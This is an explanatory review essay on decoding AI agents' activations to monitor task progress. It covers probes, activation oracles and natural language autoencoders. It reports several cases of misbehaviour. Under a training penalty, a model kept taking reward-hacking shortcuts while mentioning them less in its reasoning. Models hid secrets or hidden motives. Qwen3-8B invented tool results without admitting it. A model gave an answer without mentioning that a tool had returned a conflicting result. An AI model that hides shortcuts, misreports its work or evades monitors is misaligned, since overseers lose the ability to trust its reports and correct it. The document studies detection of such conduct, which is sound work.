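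A yes-or-no answer carries even less information. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) asked models whether proposed answers to planning questions were valid. The models were right 50% of the time and the probes 66%. If half of the proposed answers were valid, a model could score 50% by always replying "valid", even if it consistently gave that word a higher probability for the valid ones. A better threshold on that probability might close some of the gap without a probe.

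The model's stated answer, the untrained side of the comparison, also depends on how the question is worded. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that stated confidence changes with the prompt, yet most benchmarks use only one. In Zheng and colleagues' results, Qwen 7B named the responsible agent in 29%, 46% and 64% of the same long runs under three different prompts, while the probe scored 61%. A study would have reported a large hidden ability if it had used only the first prompt, and none if it had used only the third.

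*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) compares methods of predicting whether an agent's run succeeded, using the same labelled runs for every method. The runs came from three coding models working on command-line, database and Python tasks. One predictor used hidden states averaged over the agent's actions, and the strongest alternative used patterns in the probabilities of the words the agent had written. The hidden-state predictor had the higher AUC in eight of nine combinations of model and task. For the largest model, its AUC was 0.81 on command-line tasks, against 0.74 for the alternative, 0.84 against 0.74 on database tasks, and 0.71 against 0.66 on Python tasks.

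This is better evidence that hidden states contain extra information, since both predictors were trained on the same outcomes. But Mammen and colleagues didn't include a written estimate of success in the comparison. The agents also always chose the most probable word, so repeating a task would have produced the same run. The results therefore can't distinguish a task's difficulty from failure in a particular attempt.

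*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) provides the missing training for text by using reinforcement learning to reward agents when the confidence they write down during a task matches the eventual outcome. On two text games, ALFWorld and TextWorld, this made the written confidence a useful early signal without lowering the success rate. The signal improved mainly at identifying which tasks the agent would fail. It improved at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task only in the early part of TextWorld runs, and not at all on ALFWorld.

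The probes that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested on coding agents had much the same weakness. If trained text and trained probes both struggle to tell attempts at the same task apart, the early part of a run may contain little information about how it will end. However, the two results come from different models and tasks, and nobody has yet trained both readouts on the same agent's runs and compared them on repeated attempts at the same task.

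## Developers' reports on keeping the signal readable

A developer may be tempted to train on a signal that predicts trouble, for example by lowering an agent's reward when it writes "skipping the contract check". The risk is that the agent stops writing the sentence but keeps skipping the check, so the developer loses the warning.

### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning too. A shortcut, or reward hack, is a way of scoring well without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that recognises the tests instead of solving the problem.

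Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives detailed figures from a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

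If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, a 26% rise would bring the total to 126 at the end. Silent shortcuts would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement, even though total shortcuts rose and silent ones roughly quadrupled. The model apparently still mentioned most of its shortcuts, but in fewer or milder words.

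In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in mentions, though it comes from a single comparison. The rise in shortcuts may have had other causes. Dragan and Popa cite the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

### Rewarding a true report

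Training an agent to report its progress accurately is different, because the reward can depend on whether the report is true rather than whether the news is bad. Suppose the office agent can't find the contract, emails the accountant the link anyway, and still gets a task reward of 1 because the grader checks only that the email arrived. The table shows the agent's total reward under two training schemes.

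| What the agent writes | Penalty of 0.5 for admitting a shortcut | Bonus of 0.5 for a report that matches the disk |
|---|---|---|
| "Contract missing, link sent anyway" | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| "All documents filed" | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The agent earns more reward for the false report under the penalty and for the true report under the bonus, but neither incentive gives it a reason to look for the contract.

The bonus also fails if an admission reduces the agent's task reward. If the developer reads the true report and withdraws that reward, the honest agent gets only the 0.5 bonus, while the dishonest one keeps the full task reward of 1.0. To avoid this, software has to check the folder in every run, whatever the agent wrote. Both agents then lose the task reward, and the honest one still gets 0.5 more than the dishonest one.

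Lidayan and colleagues could reward accurate written beliefs because they could compute the correct belief exactly. A developer can't check an agent's explanation of why it sent a link in the same way, because no file on the disk records the reason. The developer can reward only explanations that a grader finds convincing, so the agent may learn to write convincing explanations whether or not they are true.

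*The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) found that activation monitors can also degrade when developers train a model against them. It is safer to leave some signal out of training. If a decoder could turn activations into text, people could read that signal without putting pressure on what the agent writes.

### Asking questions about activations

An ordinary probe outputs a number or a label. *LatentQA*, a paper by Pan and colleagues first released in 2024, introduced a decoder that answers open-ended questions about activations in sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such decoders on a wider range of material. Their oracle is a copy of the model under study, the target model, with a small set of extra weights that they train. It works in four steps:

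1. The target model reads a text, and the researchers save its hidden states from one layer.
2. They write a prompt for the oracle that contains the layer's number, a placeholder for each saved vector, and a question such as "Is this statement true?"
3. At each placeholder, after the oracle's second layer, they add the saved vector v to the oracle's own hidden state h, scaled to the same length: h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.
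4. The oracle writes its answer.

The training set has about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about instructions that the target model received, and others are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive. In the rest, the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the saved stretch. For an 8-billion-parameter model, training took only ten hours on one high-end graphics processor, or the equivalent.

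Karvonen and colleagues then tried the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. The oracles had never received activations from a specially trained model before. In one set of these models, each model gives hints about a secret word but never writes it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. For models that follow hidden instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. But on one of the three kinds of secret, the oracle did worse than a method that used no activations and had the model continue a sentence such as "The secret is".

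An office could ask such an oracle which documents are missing, without fitting a separate probe for each one. But a correct answer wouldn't show that the agent's model had identified the missing documents. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text.

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that fail to report particular concepts even when the activations contain them.

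### Rebuilding an activation from its description

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two additional copies of the target model and needs neither questions nor known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed it at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and described it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026).

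The first copy, the verbaliser, receives a single hidden state h in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description z, usually four or five short passages. The second, the reconstructor, reads only z and outputs an estimate ĥ of the original vector. The error is

‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns to reduce this error through ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns through reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

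Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the share of variance explained. They divide the average error by the average squared distance of the hidden states from their mean, then subtract the result from 1. If the average error is 0.15 and the average squared distance is 0.5, the share is 0.7. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The two copies could achieve a low error with unreadable text by developing a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first train both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and then penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. After training on the summaries, paraphrasing a description or translating it into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

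In one case study, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and told it to use a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model wrote its answer, which the researchers interpreted as the model noticing the discrepancy rather than planning to deceive. Using a separate method that traces how internal features affect an output, they also found that the model relied more on its earlier answer than on the tool's.

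A supervisor could have found the false report by reading the log, which shows that the tool returned 492. The NLA added a hypothesis about the cause.

NLAs can also help with longer investigations. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an auditing agent had to find the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model without access to the model's training data. It succeeded in only 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA, and in under 3% without one.

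### Fluent descriptions that are wrong

An NLA's descriptions can include details that weren't in the prompt. When Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme about a carrot, one description quoted a nonexistent line, "Wearing my white jacket". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme of a text were right more often than claims about names, quotations and other details. This is a serious weakness for tracking progress, because a supervisor needs details such as "the signed contract is missing", not just themes such as "the agent is filing project documents".

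The training objective allows such errors. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a good reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to recreate the activation. Even a false detail can help the reconstructor, such as the name of a Korean king who isn't mentioned in a text about Korean history. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a related decoder whose descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were still better at classifying the same activations.

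More training doesn't reliably reduce false claims, and their rate stayed roughly flat in Anthropic's NLAs. Lek, Xia and colleagues found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) that standard training made descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also added more unsupported details. Their alternative has the descriptions distinguish between whole distributions of possible activations, which limited the growth in unsupported details in three model families.

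Claims that recur in the NLA's descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more often true, so a reader can give them somewhat more weight. The absence of a claim is harder to interpret. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but the NLA's descriptions of the tokens right next to that statement didn't mention the suspicion. So the agent's model may still represent the contract as missing even if a description doesn't mention the contract.

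In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried to reduce false claims directly. They gave NLAs that had already had 500 rounds of training another 50, in which a second model rewarded verifiably true claims and penalised verifiably false ones. The descriptions became considerably more accurate. Applying the same reward from the beginning made the descriptions vague and full of hedges. A decoder can avoid false claims by making few definite ones, so too much training pressure can degrade its text as well. The reward covers only claims that the judging model can check against the original text, which excludes most claims about the target model's reasoning.

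The amount of text needed is a further obstacle. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token run would take 5 million tokens. Bazzani and Mossing also trained a version that can describe the average of up to 256 neighbouring activations, which would cut this to about 20,000 tokens. Averaging worked well for information spread over a whole passage, but it diluted information concentrated at one token. Nobody knows whether an agent's record of a missing contract is more spread out or more concentrated.

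### Anthropic's change of priorities

Despite these errors, Anthropic has moved towards such tools. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December, the company's interpretability team explains that it has turned from trying to explain a network's mechanisms in full to safety work that should bring benefits within 6 to 18 months. A full explanation has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now runs production monitors built on translation tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. In May, Anthropic still called NLAs impractical for large-scale monitoring during training.

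One reason for the change is that written reasoning may become less informative even if nobody penalises it. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, offers some evidence on the other side. It reports that leading models are poor at shaping their written reasoning on request, which makes it harder for them to hide things there. Cheng points to an exception, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had more of this control than any other current model in October. In Google's accident, the penalty changed the reasoning through training rather than through a request, so a model's inability to control its reasoning on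 request may not protect it from careless training.

Other researchers disagree about how far to give up on understanding mechanisms. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar turn in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a year before Anthropic's. But Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most neurons even in very large models, and that the outlook for mechanistic work is far better than many feared. If that is right, researchers might eventually be able to check a decoder's description against the mechanism that produced the behaviour.

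### A test for progress

Neither the oracle studies nor the NLA studies examine how far an agent has got with a task, but developers could test this directly. In the office task, they would save the agent's hidden states at several points in each run. For each of the four requirements, they would ask an oracle whether the agent's model represents it as met or unmet. Software would check the disk, the spreadsheet and the mailbox at the same points to determine the correct answers.

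*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) has a useful format for such questions. It asks an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or deployment, with the options in each order, and averages the results. Suppose an oracle's score for "unmet" minus its score for "met" is 1.0 when "unmet" comes last and −0.4 when it comes first. The average of 0.3 is a slight lean towards "unmet", and the order of the options shifts each score by 0.7 from that average.

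Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own question-answering oracles and found that simple rewordings of the questions shifted scores by about 10% in either direction. Their training recipe was minimal, so better-trained oracles may be less sensitive to wording. But an oracle can always use the question itself to guess the answer, so the test should use several wordings.

The share of unmet requirements that an oracle finds and the share of its warnings that are correct are more useful measures than overall accuracy, which would be a poor score because an oracle that always answers "met" would do well whenever most requirements are met.

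To show what the decoder adds, the developers would also need to put the same questions to the agent itself and to a separate model with the full transcript. Some runs should include a change that left no trace in the transcript, such as an overnight disk failure. If the decoder appeared to detect those failures, its answers would be guesses, perhaps based on how often documents go missing in the test.

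Because this test measures truth rather than faithfulness, it would count "met" as wrong even if the agent's model represented the deleted contract as safe. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) deals with a similar problem by building short scenarios from fixed templates, so the researchers know what each activation contains and can judge each claim separately. Scripted office runs could serve the same purpose.

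None of these studies ran such a test. Bazzani and Mossing came closest. They gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks, such as looking up a fact or checking a status, that were impossible because a required tool was broken, and kept the runs in which it invented a result without admitting it. They applied an NLA to the invented passage, and another model judged whether the NLA's descriptions suggested that Qwen knew it was being untruthful. One description referred to "mock license records".

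Those runs all contain a fabrication, so they can't show how often an NLA's output would raise the same suspicion about an honest status report. The results also varied so much between separately trained NLAs that Bazzani and Mossing didn't use this test to compare versions of their method. A developer testing for task progress would need to train and test several decoders, because a single one could give a good or bad result by luck.
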